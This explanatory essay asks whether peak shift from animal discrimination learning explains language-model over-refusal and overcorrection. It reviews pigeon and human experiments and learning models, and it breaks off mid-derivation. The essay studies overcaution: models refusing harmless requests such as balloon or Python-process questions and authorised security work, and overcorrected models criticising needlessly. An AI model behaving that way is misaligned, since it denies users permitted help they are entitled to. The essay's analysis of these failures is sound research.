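# Can peak shift from discrimination learning explain over-refusal and overcorrection in language models?

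## Peak shift, over-refusal and overcorrection: what is being compared

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained to refuse harmful requests. This training also makes them refuse some harmless ones. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) further trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers and 256 unsafe requests with refusals. The resulting model declined to explain how to blow up a house, but it also declined to explain how to blow up a balloon and told the user to "use caution when handling balloons".

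Peak shift, a finding from research on animal learning, might explain over-refusal and overcorrection in language models. An animal rewarded for responding to one stimulus but not to a similar one often responds most strongly to a new stimulus that differs from the unrewarded one even more than the rewarded one does. Something similar might happen when developers train a model to tell acceptable requests from unacceptable ones and it ends up refusing acceptable ones. It might also happen when they try to correct a trait, such as flattering users, and the model ends up criticising needlessly. Whether it does is an empirical question, but the answer depends largely on what counts as peak shift.

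### Peak shift

In a hypothetical experiment, nine cards run from green (card 1) to blue (card 9), each slightly bluer than the one before. During training, a pigeon gets food for pecking at card 5, which is the rewarded stimulus, or S+. The experimenter then shows the bird all nine cards and counts the pecks at each. The counts form a generalization gradient, a curve showing how the strength of the learned response changes with distance from the trained stimulus. After training on an S+ alone, the curve is typically symmetrical and peaks at the S+, according to *Odour generalisation and detection dog training*.

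If training also includes card 4, but pecks at it never bring food, card 4 is the S−. The bird learns to peck at 5 and leave 4 alone, and the curve changes shape. The table shows some possible shapes, with made-up numbers in which 100 is the strongest response in each row.

| Card | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S+ alone (card 5) | 5 | 15 | 40 | 75 | 100 | 75 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
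| S− added (card 4): peak shift | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 80 | 100 | 65 | 25 | 5 |
| S− added: area shift only | 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 85 | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| S− added: monotonic gradient | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 95 | 100 |

With peak shift, the bird pecks most at card 6, a card it never saw in training, on the side of the S+ away from the S−. Pecking then declines towards card 9. Hanson first reported peak shift in 1957, in pigeons. With an area shift, the bird still pecks most at card 5, but it pecks more at the bluer cards than at the greener ones. *Peak Shift and Rules in Human Generalization* (Lee, Hayes and Lovibond, 2018) describes area shift as the more common result. With a monotonic gradient, pecking keeps rising across the whole tested range.

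In symbols, let $x^-$ and $x^+$ be the positions of the S− and the S+, with $x^- < x^+$, and let $x^*$ be the position of the strongest response. Peak shift means that $x^* > x^+$ and that the response declines again beyond $x^*$. If $x^* = x^+$, there is no peak shift, however wide or lopsided the curve is. If the response is still rising at the last stimulus tested, $x^*$ is only the end of the tested range and does not establish a peak shift.

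Psychologists take a decline beyond the peak as a sign that the learner responds to resemblance. Card 9 looks little like card 5, so it draws few pecks. They take a curve that keeps rising as a sign that the learner follows a rule such as "the bluer, the better", which is easiest to apply at the extreme. Lee and Livesey (2018) report in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* that people in simple discrimination tasks usually produce the rising curve. They also note that a very broad resemblance curve could peak beyond the last stimulus tested and so be mistaken for evidence of a rule.

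Peak shift also needs a lopsided arrangement of stimuli, typically one S− on one side of the S+. *When time matters* explains that, on the standard account, two S− stimuli placed symmetrically around the S+ cancel each other's effect. The arrangement is easy to see with colour cards, but requests to a chatbot differ in vocabulary, subject, stated purpose and much else, and it is far from obvious that the harmless ones all lie to one side of the harmful ones.

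### How a model learns to refuse

Training starts from a base model, which has learned to continue text and has no particular habit of refusing. The simplest next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, set out the usual recipe. The developer collects harmful requests $x_h$, each with a refusal $y_r$, and harmless requests $x_b$, each with a helpful answer $y_a$. Training then adjusts the model to make this quantity small:

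$$L = \alpha \sum_i \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

Here $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the supplied reply, so it is large when that probability is low. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count relative to the ordinary answers. At $\alpha = 1$ the model learns only from refusals, which corresponds to training the pigeon only on card 5. When $\alpha$ is lower, training also includes the harmless requests, which act as something like an S−.

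The formula does not mark which words make a request harmful. In an example from Xue and colleagues, a user asks for help creating a testimonial video with actors posing as customers. The training data pairs the refusal with the whole request, including "Can you help me" and "create a video", so those harmless parts can become cues for refusal along with the fraud.

A second way of training uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as preferred. When the prompt asks how to build a weapon, the preferred answer is the refusal, and when it asks how to inflate a balloon, the preferred answer is the instructions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on these pairs by raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Each pair records which answer is better, but not by how much or how far the model should go in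 the preferred direction.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring function gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score may come from a rule, such as the check for harmful replies in one method that Xue and colleagues study, or from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict people's preferences. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which limits how much training can change the model to raise the score.

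Reinforcement learning resembles the pigeon's training more than the other methods do, because the model acts first and the consequence follows. In SFT the model copies a response supplied by someone else. With all of these methods, though, a model facing a harmless request has to produce a reply, and training supplies or rewards one, whereas a pigeon facing the S− can simply not peck. Lee and Livesey discuss a laboratory task with two stimuli and two competing responses, in which each stimulus serves as the S− for the other's response. Peak shift can then occur in both directions, with each response strongest at a stimulus displaced from its own training stimulus, away from the other one. Refusal training looks more like this two-choice task than like the textbook case with one response.

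### Over-refusal and overcorrection

Over-refusal, also called "false refusal" or "exaggerated safety", is a model's refusal of an acceptable request. It typically affects borderline harmless requests, which resemble harmful ones in wording or subject. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a program written in the programming language Python. Early chatbots were notorious for such refusals. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reproduces a reply to a similar question in which a model declined to help harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Lambert adds that these refusals have become less prominent since 2023, but *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models still refused authorised security work when the request used the vocabulary of an attack.

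Deciding whether a request is "acceptable" requires a judgement. Benchmarks mostly avoid this by using clearly harmless requests, such as those whose wording also has a harmful meaning. *Blind Refusal* (2026) examines requests for help in evading unjust or absurd rules. People may disagree about whether a model should help break such rules. A refusal could reflect a policy that the developer chose, in which case there may be no failure of generalization to explain.

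Separate filters block some requests before the model itself can refuse them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, classifiers (small AI systems that flag risky requests) intercepted almost all biology questions and passed them to an older, less capable model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company had accepted a large number of false positives for the sake of caution. In August it rewrote the rules behind the classifier, which reduced biology-related switches to the older model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When this deliberately broad filter sends a question about a lab result to the weaker model, that is little evidence of how refusal generalizes inside Fable 5 itself. Lambert similarly attributes the 2023 refusals to system prompts (standing instructions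 that the deployer gives the model) as well as training.

Overcorrection occurs when training to change a trait moves behaviour past the intended point. Suppose a developer finds that a model praises every business plan, and trains it on pairs that rank a frank assessment above a flattering one. If the new model then finds fault with good plans, the developer has overcorrected.

Over-refusal is about which requests a model refuses, so the relevant dimension is one along which requests vary. Overcorrection is about how far a trait of the model's answers has moved, along a dimension that runs from fawning to hostile. A model could have one problem without the other, and they may well have different causes. Over-refusal could come from words that harmless requests share with harmful ones, as in the balloon case. A well-known candidate cause of overcorrection is over-optimization, which doesn't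 involve similarity between stimuli. Training pushes up a score that only approximates what the developer wants, and past some point the score keeps improving while the behaviour gets worse. Lambert separates this from a failure to generalize to new examples, since the fault lies in the score.

Overcorrection can also happen without peak shift. If the people who wrote the "frank" answers were harsher than the developer intended, a model that imitates them exactly will be too harsh as well. This is an overcorrection relative to the developer's intention, but the model has stayed exactly at its S+.

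### Spread and peak shift

Ordinary generalization occurs when a learned response carries over to similar cases. It is called spread of refusal here when a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones that resemble them, but still refuses most strongly the requests it was trained to refuse. Peak shift occurs only when the strongest response moves away from the negative example. A high rate of over-refusal therefore does not by itself show peak shift, just as pecks at card 3 after training on card 5 would not.

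This matters because peak shift moves the peak in a specific direction. If refusal is the response, the harmful training requests are the S+ and the harmless ones are the S−. On a line from harmless to harmful, the balloon question lies on the S− side of the house question. Peak shift would move the strongest refusals the other way, towards requests more blatantly harmful than any in training. On this reading, it does not explain why a model refuses the balloon question, which spread explains easily.

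Peak shift is a more plausible explanation if the model has learned a dimension other than harm. Suppose training taught it to react to violent vocabulary instead. A harmless question about computer administration could contain more of this vocabulary than any harmful request in the training data, because "kill", "orphan" and "zombie" are ordinary computing terms. The question would then lie beyond the S+ on the learned dimension, and the model might refuse it more firmly than it refuses real threats, which would put a harmless request at the displaced peak. To support the peak-shift explanation, a researcher would have to find a real case of this kind.

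Overcorrection fits peak shift better than over-refusal does. The flattering answer is the S−, the frank one is the S+, and needless harshness lies beyond the frank answer on the side away from flattery, as peak shift predicts. Over-optimization or a simple rule ("the less flattering, the better") would also produce an overshoot there, so its location doesn't identify the cause. Unlike peak shift, though, the rule predicts a curve with no decline at the extreme.

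No published experiment appears to have tested directly for peak shift in refusals. A test would need requests ordered along a known dimension, training examples at chosen points on it, and a measure of refusal fine enough to show a maximum. A refusal rate is often too coarse, because a model that refuses every harmful request scores 100% on all of them, which leaves no peak to find. The test would also need requests on both sides of the S+ and a comparison model trained on the refusals alone. Xue and colleagues came close in one respect. They rewrote harmful training requests as harmless ones, made these less and less similar to the originals, and measured how often a model refused at each step. But all their test requests were on the harmless side, where some refusal is consistent with both spread and peak shift.

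The evidence is therefore indirect. Experiments with animals and people establish when peak shift appears, and mathematical models of learning show what could produce it. In language models, researchers have varied the training data and counted refusals, compared deployed systems on borderline requests, and measured the internal activity that precedes a refusal. Almost none of the language model research was designed with peak shift in mind, so its relevance has to be inferred.

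## Experiments with animals and people: when peak shift appears and when it does not

### Pigeons and coloured lights

In 1956 Guttman and Kalish trained pigeons to peck a key lit with green light of 550 nanometres (nm) as the S+, with no S−. They then lit the key with 11 wavelengths between 490 and 610 nm, in random order, and counted the pecks at each. The counts formed roughly a bell curve centred on 550 nm, according to *A step to the left and a jump to the right*, a comparison of two theories of peak shift. The curve extended across the boundary between green and blue, colours that pigeons can tell apart. Dunsmoor and LaBar (2013), in *Effects of Discrimination Training on Fear Generalization Gradients and Perceptual Classification*, take this as evidence that generalization is more than a failure to tell stimuli apart.

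Hanson's full study, published in 1959, added an S−. All the birds got food for pecking at 550 nm. A control group saw only this S+, and its pecking peaked at 550 nm, as in the earlier experiment. Each of four other groups also saw a second light, at 555, 560, 570 or 590 nm, that never brought food. All four pecked most at a wavelength shorter than 550 nm, away from the S−. The shift was larger when the S− was closer to the S+.

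Livesey and McLaren (2009), in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*, report that the birds trained with an S− of 560 nm strongly preferred 540 nm, which they had never seen in training, to the 550 nm that had brought them food. Their pecking dropped sharply at 530 nm and below, so the gradient had a true peak.

Stimuli between the S− and the S+ are the closer parallel to borderline requests. Researchers use them to study animals' moods, assuming that an animal in a good mood treats an ambiguous stimulus as promising. *Making Decisions under Ambiguity* cautions that the responses may partly reflect the overlap of two generalization gradients, one around each training stimulus. In a bumblebee experiment, *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, bees that had received a high-quality reward visited the ambiguous stimulus next to the S+ more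 often than control bees did, but the two groups treated the training stimuli alike. Responses to intermediate stimuli can therefore change while performance on the training examples stays the same. The bees also visited a new stimulus beyond the S+ about as often as the S+ itself. The paper calls this a weak peak shift, though a strict definition would require more visits to the new stimulus than to the S+.

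### What the effect depends on

Peak shift requires the S+ and the S− to differ along a shared dimension, and researchers have found it only in tasks of this kind, according to *A step to the left and a jump to the right*. Training with an S− on each side of the S+ should cancel the effect. *When time matters* cites an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which people trained this way showed no peak shift.

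How the animal learns the discrimination seems to matter too. Pigeons normally make mistakes while learning, pecking at the S− and getting nothing. In the 1960s Herbert Terrace developed a gradual procedure that taught pigeons the discrimination with few or no such pecks, and birds trained this way showed no peak shift. Peak shift may therefore require the animal to respond to the S− and go unrewarded, rather than just be exposed to it. It is unclear which kind of training supervised fine-tuning resembles, since the model copies correct replies but training still corrects the probability it gives to wrong ones.

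Peak shift can also disappear when the learner sorts stimuli into categories. Spetch and Cheng (1998) rewarded pigeons for pecking after a light of one duration (S+) but not another (S−). The birds then pecked at a high rate after any duration closer to the S+ and at a low rate after any closer to the S−, so their responses formed a step with no peak to shift. *A step to the left and a jump to the right* reports a similar result in people. Students who learned to respond to a line at one angle but not another showed a peak shift, while a separate group told to treat the lines as the hands of a clock did not.

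The test itself can change the result. Experimenters usually withhold rewards during testing to prevent further learning, but the learner still sees a new range of stimuli. In 1991 Thomas and colleagues used 11 lights of increasing intensity and trained people to respond to the second but not the fourth. When they tested all 11, people responded most to a light brighter than the second, so the peak had moved towards the S−. Thomas's explanation is that people compare each stimulus with the average of those they have seen. During training the correct light is slightly dimmer than average. The test adds many brighter lights, which raises the average, so the light that is slightly dimmer than average is now a brighter one.

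Bizo and McMahon (2007) found the same reversal with durations. People learned to respond to a square shown for 0.46 seconds but not to one shown for 0.66 seconds. When they were then tested with durations up to 2.37 seconds, their responses peaked between the two training durations, but the shift was much smaller than Thomas's theory predicts.

*A step to the left and a jump to the right* followed this up with 24 students and 11 durations, using the tenth as the S+ and the eighth as the S−. The average position of the responses was 9.09, again on the S− side. This is weaker evidence than it looks because only one duration was longer than the S+, so even a symmetrical curve around the S+ would have had an average below 10.

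### Other species, and dimensions without a peak

Experimenters have found peak shift in pigeons, people, goldfish, chickens, rats, guinea pigs, horses and monkeys. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed research on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. They concluded that patterns of generalization are largely the same across species, senses and behaviours, and for both learned and inherited responses. They suggest that this similarity reflects general properties of nervous systems, or a limited number of good ways to deal with novelty.

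How responses change along a dimension depends on the type of dimension. Changing the wavelength of a light redistributes a roughly constant amount of stimulation across the receptors in the eye. On dimensions like this, the review found that the response peaks close to the familiar stimulus and that the peak isn't much higher than the response to the familiar stimulus. Making a light brighter or a sound louder adds stimulation. On these intensity dimensions, the gradient is often monotonic, and some new stimuli draw much stronger responses than familiar ones.

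Size may behave like intensity. In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats learned to approach a panel of a certain length and then responded more strongly to a panel twice as long. They had no training against a shorter panel, so the asymmetry came from the dimension itself. A rising curve therefore doesn't necessarily show rule-following, because animals also produce such curves on intensity dimensions. If a model represents harmfulness or flattery as something like an amount, it could respond most strongly at the extreme without peak shift or a rule.

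Ghirlanda and Enquist also connect peak shift with supernormal stimuli, which are exaggerated versions of a natural signal that draw a stronger response than the signal itself. Animal behaviour researchers usually discuss supernormal stimuli in connection with inherited responses, and psychologists usually discuss peak shift in connection with training, but Ghirlanda and Enquist found no difference in principle between the two biases. Other researchers have used peak shift to explain why some animals come to prefer mates with slightly exaggerated features.

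### People who can and cannot state the rule

Livesey and McLaren suspected that people usually produce rising curves because they put the difference between the stimuli into words, so they made the difference hard to notice. In their first experiment, 32 students learned to press one key for a shade of green and another for a slightly bluer green. Trials of an unrelated pattern task separated the color trials, so the students could not easily compare the two greens. By the end of training, the students were right only about 67% of the time.

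The test used 15 shades from greenish yellow to greenish blue and gave no feedback. During the first third of the test, accuracy was highest three steps beyond the trained shades and lower at the ends of the range, as peak shift predicts. By the last third, accuracy no longer declined towards the ends.

In a second experiment, Livesey and McLaren asked people afterwards whether they had noticed how the training colours differed. Of the 74 who learned the task well enough to be included, 42 described the difference correctly and 32 did not. Those who could not describe it showed a peak shift at the start of the test, which then gave way to a monotonic curve, while those who could had a monotonic curve throughout. Livesey and McLaren conclude that people generalize by similarity until they find a rule, and that the wide range of test colours helps them find one. This is plausible, but the people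 who could describe the difference had also done better in training, and they had not been assigned to notice it.

Another approach is to use stimuli that are hard to describe. Wills and Mackintosh (1998) made patterns from small abstract shapes and varied the number of copies of each shape. Neighbouring patterns shared most of their shapes, so the patterns formed an artificial dimension with no obvious name. Pigeons and people both showed peak shift on it. *Revisiting peak shift on an artificial dimension* (Livesey and McLaren, 2017) describes a later pigeon experiment in which the arrangement of the shapes mattered. When the shapes changed places from trial to trial, the peak usually shifted. When each shape kept its place, the birds responded most to the S+. Peak shift can therefore depend on how patterns vary during training, even when they contain the same shapes in the same proportions.

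Lee and Livesey directly manipulated how often a rule worked. People learned to sort patterns of nine coloured circles into two categories, one with bluer and larger circles and the other with greener and smaller ones. The experimenters told each person to attend to either colour or size. A rule about the attended feature worked on every test trial for one group but on only half the trials for the other, because the remaining trials set that feature midway between the categories. The first group produced a monotonic curve and the second a peak shift.

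The second group's curve was also peaked or monotonic depending on whether the rule had been applicable on the preceding trial. This analysis was post hoc, so it deserves some caution. Still, the experiment suggests that people remember what the examples looked like as well as the rule, and can rely on resemblance when the rule stops being useful.

### When an average shows a peak shift

Some apparent peak shifts may come from averaging and not occur in any individual. In an invented example, half of a group follows the rule "the bluer, the more likely" and rates the S+ at 60, the next bluer colour at 80 and the bluest at 90. The other half judges by similarity to the S+ and rates the same three colours at 80, 75 and 10. The group averages are 70, 77.5 and 50, which peak just beyond the S+, although the first half's ratings keep rising and the second half's peak at the S+ itself.

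Lee, Hayes and Lovibond looked for this in two experiments with 11 colours from green to blue. Colour 6 was the S+ and colour 4 was the S−. A control group saw only the S+. In the first experiment, people predicted whether a vending machine would deliver a snack, and in the second they predicted whether there would be an electric shock. The snack or shock followed the S+ 75% of the time and never followed the S−. Afterwards, people reported the rule they had used. The table shows the groups trained with an S− and leaves out people who were colour-blind or did poorly in training.

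| | Snack experiment | Shock experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People trained with an S− | 46 | 33 |
| Reported a "bluer" or "greener" rule | 34 | 14 |
| Reported judging by similarity | 11 | 18 |
| Reported no relationship | 1 | 1 |
| Highest average rating | colour 7 | colour 7 |
| Statistically significant peak shift | no | yes |

In the shock experiment, the average rating rose significantly from colour 6 to colour 7 and fell significantly from 7 to 11. People who reported a rule gave ratings that increased along the range. Those who reported judging by similarity gave peaked ratings, but they rated colours 6 and 7 about the same, and a Bayesian analysis gave moderate evidence of no difference. In the snack experiment, only one of the 11 people in the similarity group rated colour 7 above colour 6. The control groups also included people who used rules, but without an S− they had less reason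 to agree on which direction was right.

Averaging probably doesn't explain every human peak shift. Livesey and McLaren found peak shift among people who could not describe the difference between the training colours, although they averaged those people's results too. But the snack and shock experiments show that a group curve cannot show how any one member of the group learned.

### Harder discriminations in people

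Human studies conflict on Hanson's finding that a closer S− produces a larger shift. *Effects of Discrimination Difficulty on Peak Shift and Generalization* (Lee, Cahyadi and colleagues, 2024) cites two that agree with Hanson, one that failed to replicate the effect, and two that found larger shifts after easier discriminations. The paper's experiment used 21 colours with the S+ in the middle. The S− was six steps from the S+ for an easy group, four for a medium group and two for a hard group. Participants predicted an imaginary shock, first with feedback and then without it across all 21 colours.

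Peak shift was more apparent after easier discriminations, the opposite of Hanson's result. The researchers fitted a statistical model that classed each person's curve as either rising throughout or rising to a peak and then falling. Among people with peaked curves, the estimated peak was about half a step beyond the S+ in the easy group and about a quarter of a step from the S+ towards the S− in the hard group. The estimated probability of a rising curve was 66% in the hard group and 42% in the easy group.

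This does not fit well with Livesey and McLaren's idea that a hard discrimination keeps people from finding a rule. One possible reason is that the study excluded anyone who failed the training or later chose a rule pointing the wrong way. This removed 40 of 92 people in the hard group but only 15 of 68 in the easy group, and those removed may have been the people who hadn't found the rule. Either way, Hanson's finding in pigeons that a closer S− produces a larger shift has not been established in people, and it is not a safe general prediction.

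### Learned fear and avoidance

In most of these experiments, the S+ signals a reward. Refusal is closer to a response to danger, with the harmful request as the S+, and in experiments on learned fear the S+ also signals danger. Dunsmoor and LaBar showed 50 people colours between blue and green and measured sweating on their fingers, which increases with fear. The S+ was a blue-green (494 nm), followed by a mild electric shock on six of ten trials. The S− was a clear blue (489 nm) for half the people and a clear green (500 nm) for the other half.

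In the test, people whose S− was blue sweated most at 496 nm, slightly greener than the S+, and people whose S− was green sweated most at 493 nm, slightly bluer. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, so the S− affected which way fear spread. But neither group's peak was significantly higher than its response to the S+. These results are good evidence of an area shift but only suggestive evidence of a peak shift.

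Dunsmoor and LaBar kept giving shocks after some S+ presentations during the test so that fear would not fade. They expect that without these shocks, the response to the S+ would have weakened and the shift would have been more pronounced. In Livesey and McLaren's colour task, by contrast, the peak disappeared as testing continued without feedback. Withholding outcomes could therefore increase peak shift by weakening the trained response, or reduce it by giving people time to find a rule.

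Memory may also have contributed to the shift. When people were asked afterwards which colour had come with the shock, 14 of the 25 whose S− was green chose 493 nm, which was bluer than the actual colour, and 8 of the 24 who answered in the other group chose 496 nm, which was greener. People who remember the dangerous colour as further from the safe one than it was could be responding most strongly to the colour they believe is the S+.

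A displaced maximum can also appear without an S−. In *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization*, people who learned about a single danger signal expected the unpleasant outcome most, on average, when they saw a stimulus beyond that signal. The difference from the trained signal was not statistically significant. Still, if a discrimination study had no control group trained on the S+ alone, researchers could mistake a result like this for an effect of discrimination training.

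A peak-shift account of refusal needs evidence of peak shift in avoidance itself, not only in sweating or expecting a shock. Dunsmoor and LaBar cite such an experiment by Gamberale-Stille and Tullberg (1999), in which chicks that had met bad-tasting prey avoided prey with more extreme colours more strongly.

### Telling similarity from a rule

A language model may also learn by similarity, by rule, or by a mixture of the two, and the shape of one gradient won't always show which. A rising gradient can come from a rule, a very broad similarity curve, or an intensity dimension, and a peaked one can come from averaging over different learners.

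Lee and Livesey dealt with the broad-curve problem by also asking participants how typical each test stimulus was of its category. Someone who responds strongly to an extreme stimulus because it looks familiar should rate it as typical, whereas someone applying a rule can classify it confidently and still say that it looks nothing like the training examples. An experiment on a language model would also need a measure of similarity that does not depend on the refusals it is meant to explain.

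Experimenters can test one model on every stimulus, which avoids averaging over different learners. But if the model refuses some topics by rule and others by resemblance, averaging over requests could still produce a misleading peak, as averaging over people did. Researchers would have to examine the curves for each topic separately.

Asking learners how they decided is only partly informative. In the 2024 experiment by Lee and colleagues, the statistical model assigned a rule-like curve to 67.5% of the people who reported using a rule and a peaked curve to 74.1% of those who reported judging by similarity. A more informative test is to make the rule unusable on some trials, as Lee and Livesey did, and see whether a peak appears.

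## Models that produce peak shift, from Spence's gradients to neural networks

### Excitation minus inhibition

In 1937, twenty years before Hanson reported peak shift, the American psychologist Kenneth Spence published a theory that implies it. Spence wanted to explain why an animal that has learned to choose the larger of two shapes for food will often choose an even larger shape over the one that was rewarded. He argued that the animal could do this after learning only about the two original shapes, even though it seems to have grasped the relation "larger".

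In Spence's theory, reward builds up a tendency to respond, called excitation, which is strongest at the S+ and weaker at stimuli further away. Responding without reward builds up a tendency not to respond, called inhibition, which is strongest at the S− and weakens with distance in the same way. The response to any stimulus is the excitation at that point minus the inhibition. Suppose that both are bell curves with a width (standard deviation) of 1, that the S+ is at position 0, and that the S− is a distance $d$ below it. The response at position $x$ is then

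$$R(x) = e^{-x^2/2} - k\,e^{-(x+d)^2/2}$$

where $k$ is the strength of inhibition relative to excitation. The table gives the responses for $k = 0.6$. A negative number means that the animal does not respond.

| Position | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 (S+) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No S− | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| S− at −2 | −0.46 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
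| S− at −1 | −0.23 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

With the S− at −1, the exact peak is at about 0.35, where the response is 0.70, compared with 0.64 at the S+. With the S− at −2, the peak moves only to about 0.13, where the response is barely higher than at the S+. At −0.5, which lies between the training stimuli in both cases, the response falls from 0.88 to 0.35 with the nearer S−, but only to 0.69 with the farther one. The nearer S− therefore moves the peak further and suppresses more of the responding between the two stimuli.

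The peak moves because the top of a bell curve is flat. A small step from the S+ away from the S− costs almost no excitation, but it escapes some inhibition, so the response rises. Further out, excitation falls more steeply and there is less inhibition left to escape. The peak $x^*$ is the point where the two slopes are equal:

$$x^* = k\,(x^*+d)\,e^{-(d x^* + d^2/2)}$$

The table also shows that an experimenter could easily miss a small shift. If the test stimuli were half a width apart, the experimenter would not see the shift caused by the S− at −2, because the response at 0 is higher than the response at 0.5.

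If $k$ stays at 0.6, moving the S− closer to the S+ increases the shift only up to a point. The shift peaks at 0.39 when the two are about 0.6 apart, then shrinks to nothing as they merge. But an animal with such weak inhibition would hardly have learned the discrimination. With the S− at −0.5, its response would be 0.28 to the S− and 0.47 to the S+. It would need stronger inhibition to tell such similar stimuli apart, and Spence's theory does not specify how much.

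In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* (1999), Ghirlanda and Enquist make a broader version of this criticism. Spence's theory has to assume both the shape of the two curves and how they combine. They point out that bell curves cannot add up to the ever-rising gradients that animals show for loudness and brightness. Simple addition also fails when there are two rewarded stimuli, as Kalish and Guttman found with pigeons in the 1950s.

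*Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants* tested the subtraction more directly. The study fitted a bell curve to the responses of ants trained on one odour, added an inhibitory curve around a second, unrewarded odour, and compared the result with the responses of ants trained on both. The combined curve accounted for only part of the ants' behaviour. The study fixed both curves at the same height, which amounts to setting $k$ to 1, and this may explain some of the misfit.

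Subtraction also predicts too low a peak. In the table, adding an S− lowers the highest response from 1.00 to 0.70 or 0.93, but pigeons often respond more on the rewarded side after discrimination training than before. Psychologists call this behavioural contrast, and *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* treats it as an effect that accompanies peak shift.

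### Learning from errors

Donald Blough's 1975 model derives the amount of inhibition from the learning process. Each stimulus activates many small elements to different degrees, and similar stimuli activate overlapping sets. McLaren and Mackintosh describe a common version, in which each element is tuned to one point on the dimension. A green light strongly activates the elements tuned to that green and weakly activates those tuned to neighbouring shades, so activity across the elements forms a bell curve.

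Each element $i$ has a weight $V_i$, which starts at zero. The response to a stimulus $s$ is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by the activity $a_i(s)$ of its element. After each trial, every weight changes by

$$\Delta V_i = \beta\, a_i(s)\,\big(\lambda - R(s)\big), \qquad R(s) = \sum_j a_j(s)\,V_j$$

Here $\lambda$ is the correct response (1 if the experimenter gives food, 0 if not), and $\beta$ is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the error, so nothing changes when the response is already correct. When it is wrong, the most active elements change most. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner had published the same rule in 1972 as a theory of conditioning, and engineers had known it since 1960 as the Widrow–Hoff or delta rule.

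Suppose that the patterns for the S+ and the S− overlap by 0.61, where 1 is the overlap of each pattern with itself, and that $\beta$ is 0.5. On the first trial, the bird sees the S+ and gets food. The error is 1, so the response to the S+ rises to 0.5. Because of the overlap, the response to the S− rises to 0.30, although the bird has never seen it. On the second trial, the bird sees the S− and gets nothing. The error is −0.30. If excitation had not spread to the S−, the error would be 0 and no inhibition would arise. The correction halves the response to the S− to 0.15 and lowers the response to the S+ from 0.5 to 0.41.

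Training continues until the response is 1 to the S+ and 0 to the S−. At that point, the learner has in effect added one copy of the S+ pattern, multiplied by some amount $a$, and subtracted a copy of the S− pattern, multiplied by $b$. If $K$ is the overlap between the two patterns, the two correct responses require

$$a - bK = 1, \qquad aK - b = 0$$

The second equation gives $b/a = K$. This ratio is Spence's $k$, and it now depends on the stimuli, because inhibition is stronger the more the S− resembles the S+. If overlap falls off with distance along a bell curve of width 1, the results are as follows.

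| S− at | Relative inhibition ($K$) | Position of peak | Response at peak | Response at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| −1 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| −0.5 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 1.60 | 0 |

The shift now keeps growing as the S− gets closer, as Hanson found in pigeons, but it never exceeds one width. The response at the peak is also higher than the response to the S+ alone, which partly explains behavioural contrast.

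These figures assume that training runs to completion. A very close S− requires large weights of opposite sign, which take many trials to build. A learner that stops early, or is trained with a penalty on large weights, ends up with too little inhibition and a smaller shift. This may partly explain why close discriminations haven't reliably produced larger shifts in people, who usually get far less training than pigeons. It wouldn't explain a peak that moves towards the S−, which Lee and colleagues estimated for their hardest discrimination.

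According to Livesey and McLaren, models that combine generalization with error correction fit the gradients of trained animals very accurately in a variety of situations. Ghirlanda and Enquist object that the elements in these models are hypothetical. Without knowing what activates the elements, a researcher cannot predict how much two stimuli overlap. Blough's assumptions about generalization also do not reproduce the rising gradients found when stimuli vary in intensity.

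### Overlap, and why a linear classifier has no peak

Ghirlanda and Enquist's geometric account replaces the hypothetical elements with the receptors in the sense organs. A stimulus is a list of numbers, one for the activity of each receptor. The overlap between two stimuli $a$ and $b$ is the sum of the products of corresponding activities, $a \cdot b = \sum_i a_i b_i$. Responding depends on how much more a stimulus overlaps with the S+ than with the S−:

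$$D(s) = s \cdot s^+ - s \cdot s^-$$

$D$ ranks the stimuli from weakest to strongest response, without giving response rates.

Overlap differs from similarity in that a stimulus can overlap more with another stimulus than with itself, though nothing can be more similar to it than itself. For example, if a stimulus activates two receptors at 0.5 each, its overlap with itself is 0.5. Its overlap with a stronger stimulus that activates both at 0.7 is 0.7, and its overlap with a weaker one at 0.3 is only 0.3, although both are equally distant from the original. Any theory based on similarity alone predicts that responding will decline in both directions, whereas a theory based on overlap predicts that the stronger stimulus will draw more responses than the original, as it often does in animals.

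The shape of the gradient then depends on the path that the test stimuli take through the space of receptor activities. Suppose first that they lie on the straight line through the S− and the S+, with $x = 0$ at the S− and $x = 1$ at the S+. Each stimulus is $s(x) = x s^+ + (1-x) s^-$, and substituting this into the formula gives

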